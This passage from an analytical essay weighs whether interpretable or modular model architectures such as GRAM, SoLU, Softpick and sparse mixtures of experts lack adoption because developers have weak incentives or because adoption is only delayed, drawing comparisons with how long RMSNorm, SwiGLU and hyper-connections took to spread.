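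Developers who could benefit from interpretable or modular designs may have little reason to pay for them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes private incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models as limited, probably because the developer pays for the safeguard while preventing misuse mostly benefits other people. Nobody has tested how much these incentives affected decisions about interpretable or modular designs.

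### The case that adoption is only delayed

The newest proposals have had little time to spread. Roland and colleagues announced GRAM in July 2026, and a large training run takes months to plan and complete, so GRAM's absence from production models in October 2026 is weak evidence that developers have rejected it.

Successful changes often took years to be adopted. Researchers proposed RMSNorm in 2019 and SwiGLU in 2020, and both were part of Meta's Llama 2 by 2023. In 2021, Narang and colleagues observed that the most widely used transformers still included few of the modifications proposed since the original design. Hyper-connections took about two years to go from their first paper to DeepSeek-V4.

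Saving computation might also make models more readable, even if developers don't aim for that. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses between 1.4% and 2.9% of its main network's parameters on each token, and Schug notes that large mixtures of experts are becoming sparser. In earlier experiments, neurons tended to be more readable in mixtures that used a smaller share of their experts. If that pattern holds in much larger models, increasing sparsity could make their neurons more readable too.

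Schug takes this further by making each expert a single neuron. leogao and colleagues are also interested in weight-sparse mixtures of experts. They think using only some parameters on each token might let a model have more nonzero weights without mixing unrelated computations.

Softpick, the only modification that passed both of Zhao and colleagues' tests, is also promising. It sets attention to exactly zero for tokens that would receive less than an equal share. This removes links between tokens and slightly improves accuracy, so sparsity doesn't always make a model worse. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether Softpick made the model easier to understand.

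However, every successful precedent performed better or used fewer resources. Pressure for efficiency favours readable designs only when they also offer one of those benefits, and the evidence that they do is still limited. Models with sparse weights, for example, have so far needed far more compute than dense ones.

Delay is also a poor explanation for SoLU, which has gone more than four years without known adoption, longer than SwiGLU took to reach Llama 2. Delay is a more plausible explanation for removable modules, whose penalties are small and whose benefits have so far persisted in larger models. A successful test on a large mixture-of-experts model, followed by ordinary post-training, would remove two of the main technical reasons to wait. If developers still didn't use the modules after that, weak incentives or satisfaction with existing safeguards would become the more likely explanation.
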